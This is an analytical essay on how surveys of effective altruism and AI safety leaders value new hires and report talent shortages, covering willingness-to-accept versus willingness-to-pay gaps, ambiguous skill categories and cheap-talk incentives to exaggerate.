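Some hires may really be worth far more than the people who would have replaced them. 80,000 Hours mentions estimates that researchers' output varies as much as a hundredfold, though an employer can predict only some of that variation. An organisation that hires only its best applicants is also choosing from the top of the range, where the gaps between one person and the next are largest. Among 100 people whose ability follows a bell curve, the gap between the first and second is typically about as large as that between the 36th and 50th.

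How much the world gains from a good applicant depends on what the runner-up does next. A commenter on 80000_Hours' survey announcement gave the example of two candidates who would produce $500,000 and $400,000 of value a year. The organisation gains $100,000 by hiring the better one. If the runner-up finds an equally good use for their skills, the world gains the full $500,000. If the runner-up can't find such work and donates $50,000 a year instead, the world gains $150,000.

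The commenter had once assumed that runners-up would nearly always find similar work. By late 2018 this no longer seemed likely, because so many good applicants were failing to get junior jobs at these organisations. The 2018 question didn't settle this, since leaders could value the lost hire without considering whom they would hire instead or where that person would come from.

### Willingness to accept and willingness to pay

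Economists have known for decades that people ask for much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) cites the classic experiment in which the median owner of a coffee mug wanted $7.12 for it and the median buyer offered $2.87. A 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell found that the ratio of asking price to offer averaged about 7 across many kinds of goods. A more recent review, *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014), found an overall ratio of 3.28. The ratio was smaller for ordinary private goods than for things people don't normally buy, such as a cleaner environment, for which it was 6.23.

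The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses weigh about 1.955 times as much as gains. If value rises in proportion to quantity, and a seller feels the loss of the good as keenly as a buyer feels the loss of the money, then:

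willingness to accept = 1.955 × true value

willingness to pay = true value ÷ 1.955

The ratio between the two is 1.955², or 3.8, not far from the 3.28 that Tunçel and Hammitt found. But a 2024 study by Chapman and colleagues, which Charles-Cadogan describes, found no correlation in large representative samples between people's loss aversion about risks and the gap between their buying and selling prices. Another theory is that people are cautious when they don't know what a trade is worth, so they ask for a lot as sellers and offer little as buyers. That would fit leaders who had a couple of minutes to put a dollar value on a colleague.

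Applying the loss aversion estimate to the 2018 median of $3 million would imply a true value of about $1.5 million. Dividing the median by either of the two average ratios instead gives a willingness to pay of about $900,000 or $430,000.

These adjustments show roughly how much the choice of wording could matter, but they don't apply directly to managers valuing staff. Tunçel and Hammitt found a smaller gap among people with experience of valuing the good in real markets. Leaders regularly decide what to pay staff, but not what lump sum they would accept to go without an employee for three years. The gap also tends to be larger for things without close substitutes, and leaders described their senior colleagues as very hard to replace.

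An organisation's budget also creates a gap between the compensation it can ask for and the amount it can pay. A charity that spends $1 million a year can ask for $3 million in compensation, but it can't pay $3 million for a hire. 80,000 Hours warned in 2018 that leaders would have answered differently if the money had come out of their existing budgets.

### Imagined trades

None of these surveys involved real payments, so the answers may show hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would trade in an imagined choice and what they do in a real one. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) reviews a large body of research in which people generally say they would pay more than they really do. Pooled results for consumer products suggest that the gap is wider for expensive and specialised items, and hiring a research director is more like buying one of those than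 making an everyday purchase.

Nobody knows how much to discount a leader's answer on this basis. Most of the experiments compare what people say they would pay with what they actually pay, whereas the leaders said what they would accept. Researchers also can't test the leaders' answers with a real trade, as they can when selling a mug to a volunteer, because they can't arrange for a director of operations to stop working for three years.

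In another 2018 question, 80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add certain people to the community immediately. The median was $2.5 million for someone able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and $1.43 million for someone able to join an AI strategy team at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute. These figures are the closest the early surveys came to pricing AI safety staff, but they rest on 18 answers from people who were asked about another organisation's money. Respondents also had to guess how Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent it. Some may have pictured grants it would make that year, and others its least valuable spending decades later.

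This question roughly tests whether leaders, like many people in such surveys, give similar values to very different amounts of the same thing. 80,000 Hours expected higher figures here because the new person would join permanently, not for three years. At the 41% discount rate implied by the question about delayed hires, a permanent hire is worth about 1.6 times as much as the same person for three years. At 16%, the median rate that respondents applied to donations, a permanent hire is worth 2.8 times as much. A senior hire worth $3 million for three years should then be worth $4.7 million to $8.4 million permanently. The medians for the types of new recruit in the survey ranged from $950,000 to $2.5 million.

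Leaders may have neglected the difference between three years and a whole career. But someone able to get a research job isn't necessarily as valuable as a chief executive. The same calculation for a junior hire gives $700,000 to $1.25 million, so the answers would make sense if leaders valued the recruits somewhere between their junior and senior staff. A proper test would ask about the same person and change only the length of time.

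### The 2024 questions

Rethink Priorities came closer to this in 2024, when it put three versions of the question to people at the Meta Coordination Forum, most of whom led or advised effective altruism organisations. For a typical junior or senior post, they said how much compensation their organisation would need to make them indifferent between their first and second choices of candidate, and how much to make them indifferent about the post staying empty. They then imagined a person with the same potential lifetime impact as a typical hire, and said how much money the whole community would have to receive to make up for that person not joining it. The mean answers were:

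| What the money makes up for | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the runner-up | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| The person not joining the community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

Within half an hour at one meeting, the same group gave values for a senior person that varied sixteenfold across three questions, so differences in who attended can't explain the variation. Most of it is legitimate, because the questions are about different things. A runner-up can do much of the job, nobody does it if the post is empty, and a lifetime's work lasts much longer than one job.

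The answers may also help explain why employers who say they value hires highly still reject applicants. Respondents valued a junior runner-up at a median of $95,000 over an empty post, and Rethink Priorities thought making a hire might cost an organisation about that much. If so, an employer could value its first choice highly and still reasonably leave a second vacancy unfilled. The senior figures fit this explanation less well, since the mean value of a senior runner-up was $994,722.

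It is harder to say how much confusion affected the numbers. Rethink Priorities had tried to simplify the earlier questions, but respondents still found these particularly difficult. Two commented that they had felt rushed, and one was especially wary of the money values because such numbers are hard to come up with in minutes. Answers to each question typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Some of that spread must be real, since a large funder and a three-person charity have different needs.

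The averages were at least in the right order, so respondents as a group seem to have understood which loss was worst, but that doesn't show they got the sizes of the losses right. The question also didn't specify how long the post would stay empty. Two leaders who agreed completely about the job could give very different answers if one imagined a year and the other imagined five.

The increase from $1.45 million to $7.3 million is difficult to interpret because several things changed at once. The period changed from a vacancy of unspecified length to a lifetime, the benefit was to the whole community instead of one organisation, and the money went to a major funder instead of the respondent's employer. If respondents thought the funder already had plenty of money, they would have asked for a larger sum.

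One of the survey's authors suspected that social desirability, the wish to give an answer that others will approve of, had inflated the values more than confusion had. The answers had been very high in every survey, even though the wording had changed, whereas confusion might be expected to produce high answers in some years and low ones in others. This is a sensible guess, but easy fundraising would also raise the answers under every wording, so their consistency doesn't point to social desirability in particular.

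### Comparing 2024 with 2018

The mean value given for a senior hire was $7.4 million in the 2018 survey and $1.45 million in the 2024 survey, which asked a clearer question. Rethink Priorities lists four reasons why the figures aren't comparable, so the drop shouldn't be read as a correction. The 2018 question was about losing an existing employee for three years, assumed that person could work for nobody else during that time, and made no allowance for a replacement.

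The change from losing a colleague to not gaining one could by itself have a large effect. The 2018 mean is about five times the 2024 mean, a gap within the range economists find between selling and buying prices. But the other conditions changed too, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from this change.

The respondents and the supply of money had also changed. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing* (2021) estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes, up from about $10 billion in 2015, while the number of active members had grown more slowly. More than a third of the $46 billion was the wealth of the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. If money became more plentiful and then scarcer, leaders who valued their staff exactly as before would still have changed their answers.

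A controlled comparison would give the 2018 and 2024 wordings to the same people, or assign the wordings at random. Without one, it is hard to explain the closest match between the surveys. Leaders asked for an average of $7.4 million for three years of a senior colleague's work in 2018, and $7.3 million for a similar person's entire career in 2024. These averages are suspiciously close, which could mean that leaders name a few million dollars whenever someone asks about a senior person, whatever the period. It could also be a coincidence, since each mean depends heavily on a few large answers.

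Using the wrong figure can lead to expensive mistakes. Rethink Priorities reasoned that recruiting one additional junior person a year would seem to justify a project budget of $2 million, but this holds only if the person would not otherwise have joined the community. Suppose a training programme spends $1 million for each senior person it places. If the person is new to the field, the hire is valued at $7.3 million and the programme looks well worth funding. If the person was already applying for such jobs and beat the runner-up, the employer gains $455,278, and the programme is worthwhile only if the runner-up also goes on to do something useful.

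### The genie question

When 80,000 Hours published its 2018 figures, it warned that it did not have much confidence in them. Three days after announcing the results, it wrote on the forum that they were far from a decisive reason to work at the organisations surveyed. By May 2019 it had concluded that the precise numbers were not reliable enough to guide job seekers, funders or employers. It still took them as evidence that leaders considered recent hires very valuable, plausibly more so than donations of $100,000 or more a year to the same organisations.

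In the 2019 article, 80,000 Hours drafted a replacement question. In it, a genie appears when a leader is about to make the next junior or senior hire. The genie offers either to create an applicant who is better than the next best by the same percentage as the last hire seemed to be during selection, or to give a sum of money to any organisations or people the leader names. The leader says how large the sum would have to be for the two offers to be equally good for the world.

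Each detail of the new question corrects a fault in the old one. Leaders value an applicant who looks the way their last hire did before starting work, so the answer is an ex ante value. They compare that applicant with the next best one, which accounts for replaceability. They can send the money anywhere, so a rich organisation doesn't inflate the answer. Both offers are gains, which removes the gap between what people would pay to get something and what they would accept to give it up.

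These fixes make the question much harder to answer. A leader has to remember an old impression, turn it into a percentage, imagine a person's whole career and compare the result with the best use of the money anywhere. 80,000 Hours noted that people answer more reliably when asked about particular people in the past, and that a more convoluted question could produce less reliable answers.

Behar objected that the whole approach was wrong because no leader ever makes such a decision between money and hires. In a 2019 comment on 80000_Hours' post, he proposed asking about things organisations deal with in practice, such as what they pay compared with other employers and how hard they find it to fill a vacancy. People know the answers, and a surveyor can check them against market wages.

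This is a strong objection to treating the answers as measurements, but a weaker reason to ignore the subject, because funders have to decide how much to spend on bringing one more person into the field. They can't settle that by looking at salaries. An organisation may pay a researcher $100,000 because the researcher would accept no less and wants no more, whatever the work is worth. Leaders know more than most people about what an extra person would add, even if they are bad at estimating it in dollars.

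The answers are probably more useful as comparisons than as amounts. Someone who has little use for extra money will ask for too much for both junior and senior hires, so the error largely cancels out in the ratio between the two answers. The median for a senior hire was four times the median for a junior one in 2017 and 6.7 times in 2018. In 2024 the ratios were between four and five on all three questions.

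The second 2018 sample supports this, though only six people in it valued hires. Their dollar figures were less than a tenth of the main sample's, but their median for a senior hire was 7.3 times their median for a junior one, close to the main sample's ratio.

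## What respondents understand by "talent" and by the skill categories

In the questions without dollar amounts, leaders only had to rate how far a lack of talent held their organisation back, or tick the kinds of people it needed. They had to decide for themselves what "talent" meant, and the published averages don't show what they decided.

### Five meanings of "talent constrained"

An organisation may call itself talent constrained because few people apply for its jobs, or because many apply and few are good enough. It may have good applicants but nobody to supervise them, or no reliable way to tell which applicants are good. Or it may pay too little. An applicant and a funder should respond differently in each case:

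| What holds the organisation back | What an applicant could do | What a funder could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Few people apply | Apply, since there is little competition | Advertising and introductory courses |
| Few applicants are good enough | Find out exactly what is missing and learn it, perhaps in another field | Advanced training, or recruiting experienced people from elsewhere |
| Too few managers | Look for jobs that need little supervision, or learn to manage | Managers, management training or new organisations |
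| Too little ability to assess people | Get a work trial or a reference from someone the employer trusts | Work trials and better selection |
| Pay is too low | Ask for more, or work elsewhere until pay rises | Higher salaries |

Choosing the wrong row can make things worse. Suppose an organisation gets 100 applicants a year, ten of them good, and its managers can train only three newcomers. If a funder pays for courses that double the number of applicants, there will be 20 good ones but still only three hires. Those three may be slightly better, but the organisation will turn away 17 good applicants instead of seven.

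All five meanings appear in comments that leaders wrote in 2017, when 80,000 Hours asked what they might do if they spent more money on attracting talent. Any of these leaders could have given the same high score for talent constraint, though they described different problems. One said that more qualified people didn't really exist. Another thought the hard part was learning to trust people who could eventually do the work, and training them. A third wanted to invest in recruiting because many good candidates probably hadn't heard of the openings. A fourth faced institutional limits on pay, and a fifth might run more trials of researchers whose suitability was uncertain.

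For most jobs, "talent-constrained" now seems least likely to mean that too few people apply. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025), a forum post about effective altruism in general, proposes revisiting the phrase because there are so many applicants for each job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that many openings outside research attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

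An employer could report this because good applicants are scarce or because it can't recognise them. *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019) argued that the movement had plenty of able people but too little capacity to judge people and projects. It proposed expanding that capacity and funding more organisations, where those people would eventually find jobs. MATS found some support for the argument in its 2025 interviews, in which employers said that three-month fellowships were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. An employer who can't tell the two apart may reject both and report a shortage of independent researchers.

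A field can also need more people while its organisations can't take them because they lack managers. *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a forum post about this puzzle, asks why more money doesn't go into middle management and training. The question is relevant to AI safety too, because MATS found that organisations lack senior researchers to supervise junior ones.

Pay is the most disputed part of what it means to be short of talent. In *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, agent18 asks whether an organisation that can't afford to raise salaries is simply short of money. 80,000 Hours and some of the leaders it surveyed in 2017 have given much the same reply, that higher pay attracts few extra people and has to go to existing staff too. This explains why organisations hesitate to raise salaries, but it only partly answers agent18, because an organisation that could hire with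 a larger budget and can't without one lacks money as well as people.

### The 0-to-4 scale

In the 2018 survey, few of the organisations worked mainly on AI. The averages were 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding (the medians were 3 and 2), which does not necessarily mean that the organisations needed people nearly twice as badly as money.

A commenter on 80000_Hours' October 2018 post argued that the parallel between "talent constrained" and "funding constrained" is misleading. The commenter said it would be odd for an organisation to call itself funding constrained if it couldn't use more money, yet organisations were calling themselves talent constrained when they couldn't use the talent available. The commenter thought "hiring bottleneck" or "organizational capacity bottleneck" would be more accurate.

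The pairing may also raise the talent score. A leader who is short of managers can report this only under talent. Another leader, who takes talent to mean applicants, might give the same problem a score of 0. The average of 2.8 combines both kinds of answer in unknown proportions.

The scale has no unit either, so a 3 for talent needn't represent as large a problem as a 3 for funding. The 2017 survey compared talent and funding in two ways, with different results. On the 0-to-4 scale, the talent score was about twice the funding score. But the average gain leaders expected from doubling the pool of applicants was only a third larger than the gain they expected from doubling their funding.

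Answers to both questions suggested that talent mattered more, which is a point in favour of the scale. But neither question accounts for cost. Doubling a $1 million budget costs $1 million, whereas nobody knows what it would cost to double the pool of applicants without lowering its quality. A funder could do more good by giving money even if the organisation would gain more from the extra applicants.

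### 80,000 Hours' 2018 correction

80,000 Hours had promoted the idea of "talent gaps" since 2015. In *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (November 2018), it accepted part of the blame for the confusion that followed. It argued that fields are rarely short of talent in general and asked people to name the specific skills they meant.

For AI, it listed four kinds of people:

- machine learning researchers, especially those able to define new areas of work, who understand AI safety
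- operations staff who can run a non-profit with fewer than 50 people and who understand the long-term issues around AI
- strategy and policy researchers who can sort out confused questions in a field without settled methods
- policy experts who could get influential government posts and are dedicated to the issue

Each description combines things that rarely go together. 80,000 Hours pointed out that this rarity is often why the gap exists, so a reported gap may be evidence that most people can't fill it. It estimated that a typical application process accepts 1–10% of applicants. Even an employer three times as keen to hire as the average would accept only 3–30%.

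Commenters on 80000_Hours' post had made similar arguments a few weeks earlier. One roughly divided jobs at organisations focused on the long-term future into senior and junior. For senior jobs, such as leading a research group, the commenter said organisations wanted nearly everyone who met a very high standard, partly because such people need little management. For junior jobs, there were more good candidates than places, and nobody could supervise dozens of beginners at once. The commenter worried that a 23-year-old management consultant might hear that these organisations need good people, give up a promising career, and spend a long time applying without success.

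80,000 Hours sometimes defined an organisation as talent constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by doing so than by earning money elsewhere and donating. This definition is at least testable, but it is flawed, as a footnote points out, because the result depends on what candidates could earn elsewhere, even when the vacancies are equally valuable. Suppose one organisation needs a chief operating officer and another needs a community organiser, and each hire would be worth $300,000 a year. If the operating officer could earn enough in business to donate $350,000, but the community organiser could donate only $20,000, then only the second organisation is talent constrained.

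The correction had limited effect. The 2019 leader survey again reported paired scores for talent and funding. The summary of the memos from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security still says that AI safety lacks talent rather than funding, without naming a skill. One reader asked which talents were missing.

### How the list of options affects the ranking

Naming skills makes a survey more precise, but the surveyor has to choose the options. The most popular of the 19 options in the 2017 list was "Good calibration, wide knowledge and ability to work out what's important", with 41 mentions when 80,000 Hours combined the needs of respondents' own organisations with those of the whole movement. (Calibration means being neither too confident nor too doubtful.) 80,000 Hours itself found this description frustratingly vague, much like asking for really smart people.

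That option was missing in 2018. The new list had 23 options, three of which covered parts of the old one:

| Option | Own organisation | Whole movement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017: good calibration, wide knowledge, working out what's important | 20 | 21 | 41 |
| 2018: "hustle" to figure out what matters most and set priorities | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 2018: forecasting ability | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2018: broad general knowledge | 6 | 3 | 9 |

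Demand for good judgement might have fallen a lot or risen slightly after 2017. The three newer options got 46 mentions between them, which would have put them first, ahead of operations with 41, but that total counts people once for each of the three they ticked. A single combined option would have got between 25 and 46 mentions from the same people. Matching the 2017 option with "hustle" alone would give a 39% fall, from first place to sixth.

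Respondents also made more choices in 2018 (361) than in 2017 (312). The old option got 13% of all choices in 2017, and the three newer ones together got 13% in 2018. This is consistent with no change in need, but doesn't rule one out. "Hustle" suggests energy and initiative, while "calibration" suggests careful thought, so some leaders may have wanted one and not the other. Nobody saw both wordings in the same year, so the results can't separate the effect of the new wording from any change in need.

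Grouping affects other skills too. The 2018 survey had three separate options for marketing, other communications, and movement-building and public speaking, which together got 27 mentions. Machine learning and AI technical expertise was a single option, with 30 mentions. It was the most relevant option for someone planning a career in AI safety, but also one of the least specific. A leader who needed a research scientist and one who needed a software engineer to train models would probably both have ticked it.

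### Needs of one organisation and needs of the field

Respondents ticked the skills their own organisation needed and, separately, those the whole movement needed. The gap was widest for government and policy experts, who ranked joint tenth among organisations' own needs, with seven mentions, and first among the movement's, with 23. 80,000 Hours added the two counts together, which put policy experts joint fourth, but it's hard to say what the total measures.

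Leaders know from experience which jobs are hard to fill at their own organisation. Their answers about the whole movement are more of a guess and may repeat what other leaders say, though the guess can still be good. If hardly any of the organisations did policy work but most leaders thought someone should, both numbers would be right. The 23 would then be a reason to found new organisations or send people into government, and the seven would be a reason for a policy expert not to expect many openings at the organisations surveyed.

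At the bottom of the list, by contrast, seven respondents said their own organisation would need more people who were extremely enthusiastic about reducing existential risk, and six said theirs would need web developers. Nobody named either as a need of the movement.

One explanation is that "need more of" can mean either that people with a skill are scarce or that an organisation plans to hire them. An organisation that plans to hire a web developer needs one in the second sense, even if 50 good ones apply. 80,000 Hours treated the question as one about scarcity when it read low scores as a sign that the community already had plenty of people with those skills. Some leaders may instead have listed the people they planned to hire. They could have put operations top because every organisation needs someone to run the office and pay the staff, however easy such people are to find.

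### "Research", "generalist", "operations" and "senior"

The categories that AI safety organisations use now have similar problems. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that many posts about hiring don't specify what they mean by "research". The word usually seems to mean technical research, as the review mostly assumes, but it sometimes includes work on law or policy. A law graduate who reads that researchers are in demand could easily misjudge whether this includes them.

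The meaning of "generalist" changed between 2018 and 2026. In 2018 the popular option was "generalist researchers", people who could investigate many subjects. In the 2026 interviews about hiring through referrals, published as *AI safety is maturing* (Linnik and Ismaili, 2026), the word meant people who run organisations or manage research. Because the two surveys were about different jobs, the appearance of generalists near the top in both years does not show that a single shortage lasted eight years.

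One commenter objected to the newer label because each of these jobs is a specialisation. The commenter also thought organisations couldn't define what they needed, and so wrote inaccurate job requirements and screened candidates badly. Linnik and Ismaili replied that the label was only shorthand for a group of non-technical roles. The shorthand is reasonable in an article that defines it, but others may repeat the finding without the definition.

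"Operations" covers jobs with very different prospects. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* distinguishes "hard ops", such as finance and law, from "soft ops", such as running programmes. Organisations can typically hire from outside the field for hard ops, but usually want people who already know AI safety for soft ops. An accountant and a programme manager would both tick "operations", but the reported shortage is mainly of people like the programme manager.

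The word "senior" may cause the most confusion. MATS mostly uses it for researchers who can set a direction and supervise others. Linnik and Ismaili call seniority a proxy for experience of how businesses, governments and other professions work. Someone with 15 years in a bank could have plenty of that experience without being able to set a research direction or supervise researchers. The 13 professionals described in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had an average of 15 years' experience and described entering AI safety as their most complicated career change.

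Employers don't agree on how much knowledge of AI safety a senior person needs. Several of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees thought a competent professional could learn enough for most non-technical jobs in weeks. On research managers, one interviewee thought a strong project manager without a background close to research would struggle, while another thought experience mattered more. A commenter doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring. If experienced outsiders can learn enough that quickly, a funder should help employers find them, but otherwise they will need substantial training first.

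### The Summit's question about the margin

The 2026 Summit survey's question about resources for various problems "on the current margin" was ambiguous in a different way. Respondents could assume that new resources were arriving and say which problems should get more. Someone who thought all the problems were neglected could then answer "more" to every one. Respondents could also assume that the total was fixed, so more for one problem meant less for another. Jan, the reader who had criticised the guest list, suspected that attendees were split between the two readings.

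The organisers scored answers from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". Answers about work on AI systems that might seize control against their developers' wishes averaged −0.14, which the organisers called perhaps the most surprising result. This average could arise even if all the attendees held the same opinion. Suppose they all think this work should get more money if total funding grows, but slightly less if it doesn't. Those who assume growth would answer "more" (+1), and those who assume a fixed total would answer "less" (−1). If 43% assumed growth, the average would be 0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14.

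Even a respondent who sincerely answers "less" may want only a small cut. Suppose this work receives 60% of all resources, and work on people using AI to seize power receives 5%. A respondent who wanted to double the second share at the expense of the first would answer "less" for the first problem, but would still want it to receive 55% of the total.

Despite the ambiguity, the survey is still useful for comparing problems. Someone who would expand everything raises the average for every problem, so these comparisons are safer than the averages themselves. Work to prevent people from seizing power scored +0.78, well above −0.14, and that gap probably reflects a real preference. Attendees who expected human-level AI by 2032 also leaned towards more work on the risk of AI taking control, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. Confusion about the question would explain this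 difference only if the two groups had tended to read it differently.

The answers are less useful to someone looking for a job, because "resources" includes both money and staff, so attendees who wanted more could have meant grants or hiring. Another question asked attendees which of 14 kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, and let them choose up to three. Only 15% chose technical safety research, but the rest may also have wanted it to grow and ranked up to three other kinds of work higher. The result is therefore very weak evidence of how many researchers employers want to hire.

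### The case for broad categories

Broad categories are still useful to someone new to the field. A student choosing between computer science and law needs to know roughly what kinds of work exist before learning which research groups need which engineers. Small surveys also can't support very fine distinctions. In 2018, 18 of the 23 skills got fewer than ten mentions as a need of the respondents' own organisations, so splitting them further would have produced mostly noise.

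MATS similarly defends its division of researchers into Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers as a useful way to describe people's strengths and weaknesses. Its interviews could also show how the meaning of a category was changing. In a comment on the 2025 report, MATS said that labs still wanted Iterators but expected AI to take over much of the Iterators' work within a few years. It said labs were therefore looking for people closer to Connectors, with better judgement about what to study. If labs had just ticked "Iterators" on a form in both 2024 and 2025, the results would have shown no change.

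80,000 Hours reached a similar view in 2018, when it considered replacing its questionnaire with long interviews so that it could discuss people's answers until their opinions settled and it understood what they meant. Linnik and Ismaili's conversations distinguished two kinds of employer that would both have reported a shortage of generalists on a questionnaire. Some looked first for commitment to reducing the risks of AI, and thought a new employee could learn the rest. Others looked first for professional skill, and assumed that anyone willing to accept the field's salaries must already care about its aims. An experienced charity manager who had never worked on AI might get an interview with the second kind and an immediate rejection from the first.

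## Who gains from a reported shortage

Leaders who understand a survey question can still exaggerate a shortage in their answer. They lose nothing by ticking "operations" on a form. If enough of them tick it, advisers may steer people towards operations, training programmes may add courses and funders may pay for both. Employers then get better applicants at no cost to themselves.

The early respondents knew that the people asking could help them. In its 2017 survey, 80,000 Hours included an optional question about how it and CEA could help organisations get the talent or funding they needed. In about half of the 16 published replies, respondents asked for particular kinds of people, such as an established economist, marketing staff or people who wanted to work in policy. One respondent asked for introductions to donors.

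These requests show a motive for strategic responses, meaning answers shaped by the effect the respondent expects them to have. But employers with a real shortage would have made the same requests, and some replies hardly fit a plan to exaggerate. One leader wrote in 2017 that their organisation wasn't hiring much. Another told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that they had forgotten about its job board and hadn't listed their vacancy there, though someone exaggerating a shortage to attract applicants would probably have started by doing so.

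### Attracting applicants and attracting donors

Most employers need donors as well as applicants, and a survey answer that attracts one group can put off the other. As 80,000 Hours pointed out in 2019, a leader who puts a very high value on a hire implies that donations achieve little by comparison. A leader who wanted money would do better to value hires modestly and complain about funding. The 2018 respondents did the opposite, so a wish to raise money is a poor explanation for the shortage of people they reported.

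Employers may still have had an interest in reporting a shortage of people. By 2017 the funder Open Philanthropy was paying up to half the budget of some organisations that build the effective altruism movement. An employer with a generous funder gains little from another donor and a lot from better applicants. But such an employer also lacks people more than money, so reporting a shortage of people is both accurate and in its interest. If employers complain most about whatever they lack most, self-interest could inflate their scores for shortages of both people and money and still leave them in the right order.

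80,000 Hours could send applicants more easily than grants, so an employer short of both staff and money had more reason to mention staff when 80,000 Hours surveyed it.

80,000 Hours also listed self-promotion among the possible biases, and leaders can show this bias without intending to. They usually choose their own senior staff, so placing a high value on a recent hire also reflects well on their own judgement. Many of the senior hires whose value they estimated in 2018 also had jobs much like their own. People who have spent years at an organisation tend to believe in its work and think highly of the people who do it, regardless of who runs the survey.

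The 2024 survey at the Meta Coordination Forum had a similar problem. Most attendees led or advised organisations that build the movement, and recruiting people is a large part of that work. When Rethink Priorities asked how much money would make up for a potential hire not joining the community, many attendees were in effect estimating the value of their own work. They could have given high figures honestly, since people who choose to work in recruiting usually believe recruits are valuable.

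### When cheap talk is informative

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it takes no money or effort. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages can be useful because people sometimes have a reason to be honest, but that talking does not reliably lead people to an efficient outcome.

Their main example is a job applicant called Sally, who knows her ability when the employer doesn't. In one version, an easy job would bore her if she is able and a hard job would overwhelm her if she is less able, so she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. In another, the hard job pays more and the employer can't easily monitor her work. Sally then says she is able whether or not she is, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

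Leader surveys include questions about which staff an employer needs and how badly it needs them. An employer that needs programme managers has no reason to tell a training organisation that it needs machine learning engineers, because it would have no use for the graduates. Its answer about which staff it needs is therefore fairly credible, but its answer about how badly it needs them is less so, since almost any employer would like more good applicants.

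Many situations fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed person whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's, and shows that this person in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

Suppose an employer's shortage is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A funder wants to give help equal to the shortage, but the employer wants 10 points more. If the funder believed the exact numbers employers reported, every employer would add 10. If the funder then subtracted 10, employers would add 20, and so on until the numbers meant nothing.

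Two vague words can work where exact numbers fail. Let employers with a shortage below some cutoff *c* say "mild" and the others say "severe". The funder responds to each word with the average shortage of the employers who use it, which is *c*/2 for "mild" and (*c* + 100)/2 for "severe". An employer exactly at the cutoff must like both responses equally, so the help it wants, *c* + 10, has to lie halfway between them:

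*c* + 10 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (*c* + 100)/2], which gives *c* = 30

"Mild" therefore brings 15 points of help and "severe" brings 65. An employer with a shortage of 20 wants 30 points of help. It truthfully says "mild" because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is.

The cutoff is always 50 minus twice the extra help that employers want. If they want 25 points more than they need, the cutoff falls to zero and everyone says "severe", so the word carries no information. Even if they want only 10 points more, no set of three or more grades would work, so a five-point scale would give the funder no more information than the two-word one.

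In the example, 70% of employers say "severe", including some with a shortage of only 31. A funder who understands their incentives can still learn something from that answer, but a reader who takes it literally will overestimate many of the shortages. Readers of leader surveys have a harder task than the funder in the model, who knows exactly how much extra help employers want.

The number of respondents can affect honesty too. Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, studied polls that a policymaker uses to set policy. They found that complete honesty can be an equilibrium in a small poll but not in a large one. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own answer. Intuitively, an exaggerated answer in a small poll may push policy further than the respondent wants.

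The leader surveys are probably not small enough to discourage exaggeration. About 35 people gave talent scores in 2018, so a respondent who wrote 4 instead of 2 would have raised the average by only 0.06 points and had little reason to fear pushing it too high. Morgan and Stocken also found that in large polls, moderates may answer truthfully while extremists don't. An analyst who doesn't account for untruthful answers gets both the average and the margin of error wrong.

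These models assume that people lie whenever lying benefits them. Farrell and Rabin note that real people seem to lie less often. They cite bargaining experiments in which people who could talk to each other did better than purely self-interested bargainers could in theory. There is no obvious reason to expect charity leaders to be less honest than the people in those experiments.

### The imagined funder of 2024

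CEA asked Rethink Priorities to find out how much more money organisations could use well. Rethink Priorities told the forum's attendees to imagine that a new, very large funder wanted to give their organisation a one-year grant. The funder would keep adding money until an extra dollar did less than half as much good as it does now, and wanted to know how large the grant should be.

The answers added up to $86.25 million, with a median of $5 million. If they came from 11 organisations, as the published mean implies, the five lowest requests totalled at most $25 million and the five highest at least $56.25 million, or 65% of the total. A few optimistic leaders of large organisations could therefore have inflated the total considerably.

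The setting encourages high answers because the question resembles a grant application in which the applicant both sets the amount and judges how well it would be spent. The funder was imaginary, but the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their involvement in funding decisions, and a large published total could encourage real donors to give more. Leaders also had some reason for restraint, because many people in this small community know one another and an absurd request could make a leader look careless with money.

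An honest leader could still give a very high answer, because the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money becomes less useful. Suppose an organisation spends $2 million a year. If doubling the budget would halve the value of an extra dollar, the leader should ask for another $2 million. If the value falls only with the square root of spending, the budget would have to quadruple before the value halved, and the leader should ask for another $6 million. A leader who has only run the organisation on about $2 million can't easily tell which assumption is right.

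The answers also don't fit well with the idea that organisations lack people more than money. If an employee costs $150,000 a year, $5 million would pay for 33 more staff. An organisation that couldn't find or manage that many would have to spend the money on something else, such as events, advertising or grants. Movement-building organisations may well be able to do that, but a small AI safety research group without enough supervisors would find it much harder. The total is therefore weak evidence of how much money AI safety employers could use.

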